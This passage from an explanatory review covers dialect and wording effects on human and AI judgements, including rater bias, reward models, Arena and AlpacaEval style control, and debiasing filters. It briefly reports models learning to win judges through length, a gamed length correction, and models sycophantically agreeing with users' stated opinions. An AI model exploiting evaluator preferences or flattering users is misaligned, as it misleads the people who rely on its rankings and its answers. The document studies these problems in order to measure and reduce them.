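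One test sentence was "That cop partner been got transferred", where the stress on "been" means the transfer happened a long time ago. One reporter transcribed it as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The transcript adds a name the speaker never used and omits when the transfer happened.

Prejudice does not explain most of these errors well. Penn Today's *How to think about African-American English* reports that reporters got about 60% of sentences right regardless of their race or experience. Black reporters, about a quarter of the sample, paraphrased the sentences better and made fewer syntax mistakes, so knowing the dialect may have helped them understand the meaning. Prejudice can also add to misunderstanding, because a listener who expects a witness to make no sense may not try hard to follow.

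The remedy depends on the cause. Lessons in AAE grammar could teach a court reporter what a stressed "been" means, but they would not have got Baugh more appointments in Woodside. Laws against discrimination might have helped Baugh, but a reporter with no ill will can still write "Ben" for "been". Concealing the witness's race from a judge reading the transcript would not help either, because even a fair judge would be relying on the wrong facts.

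### Deciding in a foreign language

Another kind of test uses bilingual people, who can read the same problem in either language. Keysar and colleagues (2012) found that the framing effect in the disease problem was smaller when people read it in a foreign language. Costa and colleagues (2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people refuse to push when they read the dilemma in their native language, but significantly more are willing to when they read it in a foreign language.

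A common explanation for why people judge differently in a foreign language is that it creates emotional distance and lets them reason more calmly. Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, accepts the results showing this difference but argues that people lose some of their capacity for moral reasoning when they use a foreign language.

Two meta-analyses, which combine earlier studies' results, support the basic effect. In *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, Circi, Russo and colleagues (2021) found that people using a foreign language were more willing to accept harm for a better outcome and less averse to risk. In *Not all bilinguals are the same*, Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022) confirmed the moral effect for footbridge dilemmas and found that more proficient speakers were less likely to sacrifice one person for several. Circi and colleagues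 found no influence of proficiency, but they did find that the similarity between the two languages mattered. In one study that Dias Costa cites, the effect appeared with Swedish and French but not with Swedish and Norwegian.

Using a foreign language does not reduce every bias. Vives and colleagues (2018) ran six large studies and found no effect on three common errors, including ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* cites another null result, from gambles with incentives. The effect is also inconsistent in the version of the trolley dilemma where saving five people only requires diverting the trolley with a switch.

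### Removing a bias or dulling a feeling?

The footbridge dilemma alone can't show whether a foreign language makes people care more about saving lives or less about doing harm. To separate these, researchers add dilemmas in which the harm does too little good to justify it. In a simple version of the analysis, U is the probability that a person decides by outcomes, and D is the probability that, when they don't, they refuse to do harm. The probability of refusing is then

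- (1 − U)D when the harm would save more people
- U + (1 − U)D when it would not, because concern for outcomes now also favours refusing.

Suppose U is 0.2 and D is 0.8 in the native language, and the foreign language reduces both by a quarter, to 0.15 and 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show what can happen:

| | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts harm that saves more people | 36% | 49% |
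| Accepts harm that does too little good | 16% | 34% |

U has fallen, but a researcher who saw only the first row would think that people had become more concerned with saving lives. The second row shows that this is wrong, because people who had become better at weighing outcomes would not accept more pointless harm. Dias Costa reviews several studies that used this or similar models and found that a foreign language reduces both tendencies. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) found a fall only in the reluctance to do harm. Neither result supports the idea that people become more devoted to the greater good.

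Weaker emotion may not be the main cause either. Geipel and colleagues (2015) found that a foreign language can reduce distress, but that this did not account for the change in moral choices. Miozzo and colleagues (2020) tested people who were fluent in both Italian and Venetian, a regional language. The two languages aroused similar emotions, yet people's decisions on both the disease problem and the footbridge dilemma differed by language.

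Dias Costa's own explanation is that moral reasons are harder to put into words than numbers are. Anyone with basic English can say that five is more than one, but explaining why it is wrong to use a stranger as a tool takes a richer vocabulary. This theory still has untested predictions, and some evidence fits it poorly. A meta-analysis of 44 studies found that manipulating how people process a dilemma, such as adding mental load, had no clear overall effect on their choices. Dias Costa replies that the load may weaken people's reasons without always changing their answers.

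None of these experiments can establish which language reveals a person's real view. Suppose a woman says in Spanish, her first language, that she would not push the stranger, but says in English that she would. Two explanations predict this same pair of answers. Her horror at pushing someone may be a distortion, in which case the English answer is better, or it may be how she recognises that pushing is wrong, in which case using English dulled a feeling she needed.

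The disease problem is easier to assess because people should make the same choice in both versions, whatever language they read. By this standard, called invariance, a smaller framing effect is an improvement, although it could occur because people take in less of the wording. Invariance also doesn't determine which programme people should choose. A researcher could show bilingual people both of their answers and ask which one they stand by, but would have to choose a language for the question.

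### People and models compared

GPT-4o's misreading of "you gon' write" in a programming problem resembles the court reporter's "Ben" error. The model and the reporter were both used to SAE and mistook an unfamiliar construction for a familiar one.

In the few direct comparisons, people's judgements have usually been steadier than models'. Subasic and colleagues found that rewording the instructions for judging texts changed models' verdicts more than people's. Changing a patient's tone or gender affected physicians' advice less than most models' advice. Cheung and colleagues found a stronger preference for inaction in models than in people. For dialect, the comparison by Hofmann and colleagues is only a loose one, because the human data are stereotypes that people stated about a named group. A closer comparison would have a model play the landlord in Baugh's phone calls.

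Rewording may also push people in a more consistent direction than it pushes models. Describing outcomes as deaths moves people towards the gamble in sample after sample, so averaging over many people does not remove the effect. In models, the effects largely cancel out across questions. But most human experiments could not detect changes that cancel out, because each person reads only one version. If 10% of people would switch one way and 10% the other, the two groups' averages would be identical. A researcher can see every switch in a model by giving it both versions in separate conversations.

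The original disease problem is a poor way to compare people with AI models, because so many books and articles explain it. A model may well have learned the expected answer from them, so testing whether the framing affects it requires an unfamiliar problem.

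## How do raters' reactions to language enter model training and rankings?

Developers pay people to mark texts as offensive or to choose the better of two answers, then train models on the results. If a rater marks a text down because of its dialect or layout, a model trained on that label can learn to do the same to texts the rater never saw. The same reactions can affect public chatbot rankings, many of which depend on votes.

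### Tweets marked as offensive

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced how raters' reactions reach programs that detect abusive language. They used two collections of tweets that online workers had already labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated whether each tweet was in African American English (AAE) using a program that had learned from 60 million tweets and census data which words go with which racial groups. Tweets with a higher AAE estimate were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

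These correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong, because the tweets differed in content as well as dialect. The first collection also drew on searches for terms from a hate speech database, which could have brought in both insults and friendly uses of the same words.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on other tweets from the same source. Of the tweets that raters had not called offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of White writers. Of the tweets that raters had not called abusive, the second marked 26.0% of those in AAE as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in English typical of White writers.

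These are errors even by the raters' own labels, so copying those labels doesn't fully explain them. The classifiers probably learned to associate certain words with the label, then applied it to harmless tweets containing those words. Perspective, a widely used commercial detector, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

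### Telling raters the dialect

In the same study, new workers rated 1,351 of the tweets. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, with a note to treat dialect as a sign of the writer's race. A third group was asked to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered yes about AAE tweets.

| What raters knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
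|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made raters significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race significantly affected whether the raters themselves were offended.

Raters may have realised that a phrase they found rude was ordinary among AAE speakers, which would make the new ratings better informed. But they may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. A study could separate these explanations by including AAE tweets that AAE speakers themselves consider insulting. Better-informed raters would still mark those as offensive, while raters worried about seeming prejudiced might not. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new ratings, so their experiment can't show how much less biased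 the resulting model would have been.

### Does it matter who the raters are?

If the reaction to AAE depends on a rater's background or beliefs, a developer could reduce that reaction by recruiting different raters. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this link in two studies. In the first, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were in AAE without swearing, five contained swearing but no AAE, and five were hostile to Black people.

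Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the hostile posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Their scores were not significantly correlated with how offensive they found the AAE posts, and were only weakly correlated with rating those posts as racist (0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation). White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

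In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative raters found the AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. But this time the AAE posts could also contain swearing. Conservative raters in the first study had found swearing more offensive even without AAE, so those in the second may have been reacting partly to the swearing.

These results give little reason to expect that recruiting more Black raters would, by itself, change how often raters label AAE "offensive". But the studies compared raters by race, and not all Black raters speak AAE, so recruiting AAE speakers might have a larger effect.

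The second study also compared raters' judgements with Perspective's scores. For AAE posts, the correlation between the scores and racism ratings was 0.14 higher for raters who believed there is one correct way to use English than for those who did not. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that a detector's scores can match some people's judgements more closely than others' without anyone having chosen whose judgements they should match.

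### From choices to reward models

A common way to train a reward model on raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r so that

log-odds(A beats B) = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose raters see two equally good answers, one in Standard American English (SAE) and one in African American English (AAE), and choose the SAE answer 55% of the time. The reward model would learn to score SAE higher by the log-odds of that choice, log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, whereas an even split would produce no gap. Because the SAE version always scores higher, a chat model trained on these scores could come to write SAE almost every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, but a slight preference among raters can still make the model strongly favor SAE.

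Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for such a preference. They took 1,843 requests from an existing benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to convert all the texts into AAE by applying ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling that reflects pronunciation. A reward model is accurate on an item if it scores the better answer higher.

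All 17 models were less accurate in African American English (AAE), by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number. When the request and answers were in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), it scored the number higher. Mire and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little AAE, in which case the drop would partly reflect difficulty interpreting AAE, not only a preference against it.

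All 17 models scored SAE answers above AAE answers with the same content, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. They preferred SAE answers even when the request was in AAE. It's unclear whether this is a fault by the standard of accommodation, which holds that a reply should suit the user. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable than one that used SAE.

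### The result changes when people write the AAE

Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts in which people wrote both the SAE and AAE versions, including the 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. Six models gave significantly higher scores to SAE, nine gave significantly higher scores to AAE, and two showed no significant difference. Values of d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34, with negative values meaning higher scores for AAE.

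The two sets of texts differ in more than who wrote the AAE. The human-written pairs are mostly social media posts, which the researchers had to score with an empty prompt. Reward models are trained to score replies to requests, so their scores for these posts are hard to interpret.

The AAE texts in the machine-made set are altered copies of SAE originals, while for the human-written set people mostly started from AAE and rewrote it in SAE. A reward model that scored originals higher than rewrites would therefore seem to prefer SAE in the first set and AAE in the second. This could explain some of the reversal but not all of it, because six models still scored SAE higher in the second set.

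Yang tested ten other reward models in *The Dialect Tax*, using the reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten by hand. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE version of a problem and once after the AAE version. Five models gave significantly higher scores after SAE, three gave higher scores after AAE and two showed no significant difference. On average, scores were higher after SAE for programming problems and after AAE for logic and planning problems. The effects were small (d of at most 0.25) and went in both directions, so Yang's description of them as dialect "penalties" is too strong.

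These differences may also matter little in training. A developer usually compares several answers to the same request. If a reward model takes half a point off every answer to an AAE request, the gap between a good answer and a bad one stays the same, so training would still favour the good one. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is more informative because it checks whether the reward model still picks the better answer.

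Yang also asked the models to score single words as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some words, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in AAE texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in SAE texts. Nine of the ten models gave higher average scores to the words from AAE texts. But speakers of many varieties say "wanna", and "Calculate" would be an odd answer to that question in any dialect. The scores therefore probably depend more on how well particular words suit a strange question than on their association with AAE.

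| Test | Who wrote the AAE | What was in AAE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, benchmark | A program | Answers | All 17 models preferred SAE |
| Mire and colleagues, mostly tweets | People | Posts without a prompt | 6 preferred SAE, 9 AAE, 2 neither |
| Yang, reasoning problems | People | Questions | 5 gave higher scores after SAE, 3 after AAE, 2 neither |
| Yang, single words | Mixed | One-word answers | 9 of 10 models gave AAE words higher scores |

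Dialect text generated by a program is cheap to produce, usually keeps the original meaning, and lets researchers know exactly what changed. In an earlier check of the spelling rules on social media texts, linguistics students who spoke AAE rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model's low score for such text may therefore reflect awkwardness that an AAE speaker would also notice. The same caution applies to Törnberg's finding that AAE made people seem less hireable, because those AAE texts also came from a fixed list of rules.

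Synthetic dialect can understate a problem rather than exaggerate it. In Lin and colleagues' reasoning tests, AAE generated by a program lowered accuracy less than AAE written by people. Researchers therefore can't treat results from synthetic text as an upper or lower limit on the real effect. A better test of reward models would use answers that AAE speakers wrote to ordinary requests. Half the pairs could start from an AAE original and half from an SAE original, so that any preference for originals would cancel out.

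### Length and formatting

Raters and LLM judges also react to an answer's length and formatting. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a standard set of answers from GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The wording of a judge's instructions can also affect its choices, but those instructions stayed the same here.

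AlpacaEval originally did not adjust for answer length because people, like its AI judge, tended to prefer long answers. Its creators later found that models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses human votes. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a method called style control, which Arena introduced in August 2024. Both rankings add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

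log-odds(A beats B) = quality difference + β × style difference

A computer finds the quality scores and β value that best fit all the results. If models tend to win more often with their longer answers than with their shorter ones, β for length will be positive. The ranking then leaves out the style term to estimate how often A would win if both answers had the same style.

Arena measures the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 (20/60). Arena treats the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists in a similar way. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. Of these, AlpacaEval adjusts only for length, using a curve that flattens for very large differences. It also includes a term for the difficulty of each request.

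Suppose A's answers are twice as long as B's, so the style difference is 1/3, and β is 0.9. The style term is then 0.30. If A wins 60% of the votes, its log-odds are log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Subtracting 0.30 leaves 0.105, or a win rate of about 52.6%, so most of A's lead came from length.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. An older version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose 20 places. Open models trained on preferences fell furthest, which fits the suspicion that some had learned to win by writing more. On Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

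### When is the subtraction a correction?

Subtracting the style term removes a bias only if users don't value the style for itself. Someone learning to cook may want a long recipe with a numbered list, while someone checking a date probably wants one line. In the example, suppose 0.20 of the 0.30 comes from users who find the extra explanation useful and 0.10 from users who mistake length for thoroughness. Only the 0.10 is an error, and subtracting it leaves 0.305, a win rate of about 57.6%. If all of the 0.30 reflects what users want, the original 60% was right.

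The votes can't show which of these figures is correct, because each explanation predicts the same votes. Dividing the 0.30 would require other evidence, such as whether users of the longer recipe cooked a better meal. The corrected figure of 52.6% estimates only how the models would compare if their style were equal. A user choosing a chatbot may care more about the answers it actually gives.

Even if users don't care about length itself, they may prefer longer answers because those answers contain more useful material. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. β would then include some of the benefit of the reasoning, and the subtraction would take away credit the model deserved. They propose randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of useful content.

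The opposite error is also possible, because the "quality difference" includes every preference that the style terms leave out. If voters marked down answers in AAE, Arena's four style features would not capture the penalty, so it would appear as lower quality. Adding a dialect term would help only if models gave enough answers in AAE to estimate its effect.

Dubois and colleagues checked their correction by comparing AlpacaEval's ranking with Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). This suggests that the correction brought the LLM judge closer to human voters. However, the comparison predates Arena's style control, so the votes still reflected voters' own preference for length. Closer agreement with voters also doesn't guarantee better behaviour in other respects. *Style Outweighs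 Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

A developer can exploit the correction as well. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the standard answers and about the same length. The regression attributed the losses to the short answers' length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction therefore raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the length term could explain reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

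### What the rankings do now

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of Arena's style adjustment that also accounts for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better answers, so adjusting for tone, like adjusting for length, may remove real differences in quality.

Style control appears to be the default for ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena returned its ranking of web-search models to the plain Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects there. How much raters value a heading or a long answer seems to depend on the task, so a style coefficient (β) estimated from chat may be wrong for search.

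In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two more effects in votes it collects during ordinary conversations with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Favouring the left is a much clearer bias than favouring length, since nobody wants an answer because of its position on the screen. Favouring the same company is less clearly a bias, because a user may have good reason to prefer a reply that continues in the same manner, even if this gives one company an advantage.

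Since June 2026, Arena has used both votes and user behaviour to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. For example, it measures whether users download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. This may reduce the influence of an answer's style, but a download shows only that the user wanted the file, not that its contents were correct.

Votes can also affect training. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena that was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and promised new rules (Willison, 2025). Arena's policy of April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model privately, and Arena gives them conversation data to help them improve it. A developer who releases whichever version scores best is selecting for everything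 that voters like, including any stylistic feature that the ranking doesn't adjust for.

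## Can rewriting the text remove the bias?

Arena corrects for style by adjusting scores, while other developers change the text itself. An input filter rewrites a text before a model or a person judges it, and an output filter changes a model's output before anyone reads it.

If an input filter turns two wordings of the same content into identical text, even a prejudiced judge cannot treat them differently. A filter that replaced every text with a blank page would also prevent different treatment, so researchers have to measure how much content a filter removes as well as how much bias.

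### Translating questions into the standard

Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, tried translating questions about privacy policies into Standard American English (SAE) before answering them. One copy of a model uses a short description of the user's dialect to translate the question, and a second copy answers it. The first copy then compares the answer with the original question and can prompt the second to reconsider, up to twice.

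In the main test, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a sentence from a policy answered a question. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines precision P (the share of accepted sentences that were right) with recall R (the share of right sentences that it accepted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Method | SAE | Rural AAE | Average of six varieties | Largest gap between varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
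| Answering directly | 0.394 | 0.344 | 0.335 | 0.093 |
| Answering directly, with worked examples | 0.605 | 0.573 | 0.565 | 0.058 |
| Translation and review | 0.601 | 0.588 | 0.587 | 0.025 |

The headline rise from 0.394 to 0.601 is for questions already in SAE, so translation from a dialect can't explain it. The other five varieties gained 0.26 on average, compared with 0.21 for SAE, so about four-fifths of their gain probably came from better instructions and the second look, which help everyone. The narrower gap between SAE and the other varieties is the best evidence that translation helps dialect speakers. Even this may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the five varieties on which untreated models had done worst, and some of those low scores could have been due to chance.

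Klisura and colleagues checked more than 500 translations and found no invented content. However, a program had made the dialect questions from SAE ones, so the translator had an SAE original to recover each time. Real speakers' questions can be harder to translate. For example, "they been sold my data", with the stress on "been", means that the company sold the data long ago. Translating it as "they have been sold my data" would make the company the buyer instead of the seller.

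Keeping the original question lets the reviewing model catch such mistakes. It objected to 23% of the first answers. Of these objections, 63% corrected an error and 24% introduced one.

The method also requires identifying the user's dialect, which models often get wrong. This may matter less than expected. When the researchers removed the dialect's name and description from the instructions, the average score fell from 0.577 to 0.521 before review, but only from 0.597 to 0.589 after review. They did not test the effect of giving the model the wrong description.

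### Hiding where a writer comes from

A filter can also be designed to hide who wrote a text. In *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, Barker and Kazakov (2023) took 10,000 reviews of Disneyland parks by visitors from ten countries, removed the names and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the reviews in four styles. They then trained two programs on each version to guess the reviewer's country. The table shows the results for the more accurate program. Always guessing the most common country would be right 25% of the time.

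| Version of the reviews | Correct guesses of country | Correct guesses of star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Names removed | 47.5% | 56.4% |
| Simple English | 39.2% | 57.9% |
| Neutral English | 32.9% | 56.6% |
| British English | 35.6% | 56.8% |
| Formal English | 36.9% | 57.8% |

Rewriting the reviews in neutral English removed about 70% of the program's advantage over always guessing the most common country. But making every reviewer sound like an Englishman worked almost as well. A filter can hide differences between writers by making them all sound alike in any variety of English, so these results give no reason to regard the variety it imposes as neutral.

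Some of the fall must be due to shortening, because the reviews could be 100 words long and the rewrites had a limit of 50 tokens. But all four styles had the same limit, so shortening can't explain why rewriting in neutral English hid more than rewriting in simple English.

Shortening also makes it easy to lose details. The word "queue" appeared in about 13% of the original British reviews but in only 1% of those in simple English. Replacing it with "line" or "wait" would keep everything another visitor needs, but dropping the complaint would remove the point of the review. The star ratings don't show which happened, because a program can tell that someone liked the park without knowing that they waited two hours for a ride.

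Content can also reveal where a writer comes from. After the rewriting, the program relied more on words such as "matterhorn", the name of a ride in the Californian park. Removing such words would also hide which park the person visited. In a job application, a university in Lagos or ten years at a firm in Leeds might give a similar clue. A filter can't remove every clue to an applicant's origin without removing some of their qualifications.

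Barker and Kazakov measured only how well a program could guess a country. They did not test whether anyone made fairer decisions after reading the rewrites.

### Turning a claim into a question

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) used rewriting to reduce sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and worded each in 11 ways, from a plain question to "I am convinced that…". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two LLM judges scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

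Replies to claims scored higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. The gap was 24% of the scale, and scores for claims rose with the user's certainty. The researchers then tested several treatments of the claims. Their statistical model gives each treatment a coefficient on a log-odds scale. If two treatments have coefficients b₁ and b₂, the odds of scoring above any given level are e^(b₁ − b₂) times as high with the first as with the second.

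| What happened to the claim | Coefficient | Odds of a higher score, relative to no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.13 | 1 |
| The model was told not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The model rephrased the claim as a question, then answered | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Another model rephrased it, and the answering model saw only the question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Rephrasing worked best when the answering model never saw the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes", which leaves the opinion in the text, had only a small effect. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 questions and found that all of them were susceptible to users' opinions. The models differed in how readily they followed an opinion and, separately, in how much its wording affected them. Softening the wording should help only with the effect of wording, while removing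 the opinion could help with both.

Part of the improvement may come from how the judges measured sycophancy. They looked for excessive agreement and for failure to challenge the user's views, and a plain question contains no view to agree with or challenge. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study can't show that the replies became more accurate.

The filter removes any sign of how certain the user is, and sometimes of which view they hold. In one example, it turned the claim that short daily mindfulness exercises do not make a meaningful difference to anxiety into the question of whether they do. The filter is probably worth using for a general question like this, because a stranger's conviction is weak evidence about mindfulness. It would be a mistake to use it if somebody wrote "I'm convinced I should stop taking my tablets", because a doctor would want to know that the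 patient had already decided, and a general answer about the benefits of tablets might not address the urgency. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues warn that automatic rephrasing could alter a user's intent in medical and mental health conversations.

### Detecting and replacing words

Most output filters look for biased words and replace them. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, built the system that many later ones resemble. They collected about 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, each a sentence before and after an editor changed it to meet the site's neutral point of view policy. For example, one editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on".

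The more controllable of their two systems has a detector and an editor. The detector estimates the probability pᵢ that word i is biased. The editor represents each word as a list of numbers, hᵢ, and the system adds a learned list, v, in proportion to that probability:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + pᵢv

If pᵢ is near zero, the editor receives the word almost unchanged and usually copies it. If pᵢ is near one, the added numbers cause the editor to replace or delete the word. A person who thinks the detector is wrong can set the probabilities by hand.

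On sentences where the Wikipedia editor had changed one word, the system made exactly the same change 46% of the time. This underestimates its success, because a sentence can have several acceptable neutral versions. The researchers examined 50 failures from their systems and judged that about 40% were valid alternatives. Crowdworkers (people paid for short online tasks) who compared the sentences before and after editing rated the system's versions less biased by 0.47 points on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.55 for the Wikipedia editors' versions. However, both the system and the experienced editors reduced the bias partly by changing what the sentences meant. On a scale from 0 (identical meaning) to 4 (totally different), the system's edits scored 1.0 and the editors' 1.1.

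In one of the researchers' own examples, their system edited a headline saying that a politician had been "exposed" as unprincipled, changing the word to "described". "Exposed" implies that the charge is true, while "described" implies only that somebody made it. The change makes the headline more accurate if the charge is unproven, but if there is good evidence for the charge, it hides that evidence. The system doesn't check facts, so it can't distinguish between these cases. In another example, a user selected the word "massacre" and the system replaced it with "incident", which doesn't convey that anybody died.

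### Later filters

*Dbias* (2022) applies a similar design to news. It masks biased words, suggests replacements and reports the estimated probability of bias before and after. In 2023 the Vector Institute, a research institute in Toronto, released a tool called UnBIAS. Coatsworth and Raza (2023), in *Neutralizing Bias in AI*, illustrate it with the sentence "Men are naturally better than women at sports". The tool's suggested replacement begins "Individuals of different genders can excel in sports". They say the tool is meant to keep the original meaning, but the replacement makes a different claim, and someone could believe both. A newspaper that used the tool on a politician's speech would misreport what the politician said.

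*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's newer tool, which marks each phrase it classifies as biased, explains why, suggests a replacement and rewrites the whole text. This at least lets a writer reject an edit. The researchers tested two versions on 175 biased and 175 unbiased news samples, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The larger version removed about 61% of the bias by the judge's estimate, and the smaller one about 58%. The smaller version found 85% of the biased words, compared with 71% for the larger one, but was worse at recognising unbiased text, scoring 3.4 out of 5 against 4.2.

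These scores measure the filter's agreement with GPT-4o-mini about what is biased, which is weak evidence that either is right. Filters that learn from human edits have the same problem. *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias! Multi-Category Bias Mitigation Using LLMs* (2024) reports that many sentences people had supposedly corrected still contained subjective bias, and offers 1,507 new sentence pairs as a replacement. A filter trained on the old pairs would learn to leave some of that bias in place, and training it on the new pairs would teach it their creators' idea of a neutral sentence.

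### Choosing among several outputs

A filter can have the model produce several versions of a sentence and keep the one that scores best for fairness, instead of editing a single version. *BiasFilter* (2025) uses this kind of selection. In tests on four open models, its text usually had lower bias scores than text from other methods, across age, gender, race and religion.

Selection avoids clumsy substitutions such as "incident" for "massacre", because the model writes each candidate as a whole. But the result depends on the scorer, and even a slight preference can have a large effect, as it can in training. Suppose a model writes half of its candidates in African American English (AAE) and half in Standard American English, and the scorer slightly favors the latter when texts are otherwise equal. If the filter picks the best of four, the output will be in AAE only when all four candidates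 are. That happens one time in 16, so the share of outputs in AAE falls from 50% to about 6%.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) report a related harm in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tested several detoxification methods, which make a model produce less abusive text, and found that models became less useful when continuing text that was in AAE or mentioned minority groups. They traced this to false associations in the data the methods use to learn what counts as toxic.

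If used as an output filter, one of the classifiers that Sap and colleagues tested would block harmless AAE tweets about five times as often as harmless tweets in English typical of White writers. But a developer who measured only toxicity would see an improvement, because the filter would also block abusive text.

### Models against Wikipedia's editors

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, compared newer language models with Wikipedia's editors. They first asked three models whether each of 300 passages was biased or neutral. Half the passages came from before an editor's correction and half from after it, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The highest accuracy was 64%. Quoting Wikipedia's policy in the prompt made no significant difference.

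The models also erred in opposite directions. Without examples to follow, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium labelled too many of them neutral. Two newspapers using these models to check the same article for neutrality could therefore get opposite advice.

GPT-4 did better when asked to rewrite the biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed. It also made many changes they had not, including grammar corrections, although it was told to make minimal edits. It added more than it deleted, whereas the editors mainly deleted. A volunteer would have to check each added phrase.

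Crowdworkers who did not know which rewrite was the model's nevertheless preferred it, with 70% rating it more neutral and 61% more fluent. GPT-4 may have applied the policy more thoroughly, as Ashkinaze and colleagues thought it sometimes did. But its smoother grammar may also have made the text seem fairer, and the neutrality ratings would then partly reflect a wording effect. Having crowdworkers rate the editors' rewrites with only the grammar improved would help to separate these explanations. Crowdworkers and editors also disagree about which words are biased. In the earlier study by Pryzant and colleagues, crowdworkers asked to find the biased word in a sentence picked the one an editor had changed only 54% of the time.

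Journalists had similar trouble with unnecessary edits. *BiasBlocker* (Nguyen, Baris-Schlicht and colleagues), a report on a 2023 newsroom project, describes asking ChatGPT to make news sentences unbiased. ChatGPT changed "fierce" to "passionate" in a sentence that needed no correction, probably because the request implied there was something to correct. In another sentence, "right-wing activists" who were "swarming" legislators became activists "from various perspectives" who were approaching them. This edit removed the hostile wording, but it also made the sentence false if only right-wing activists were there.

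### Two edits, word by word

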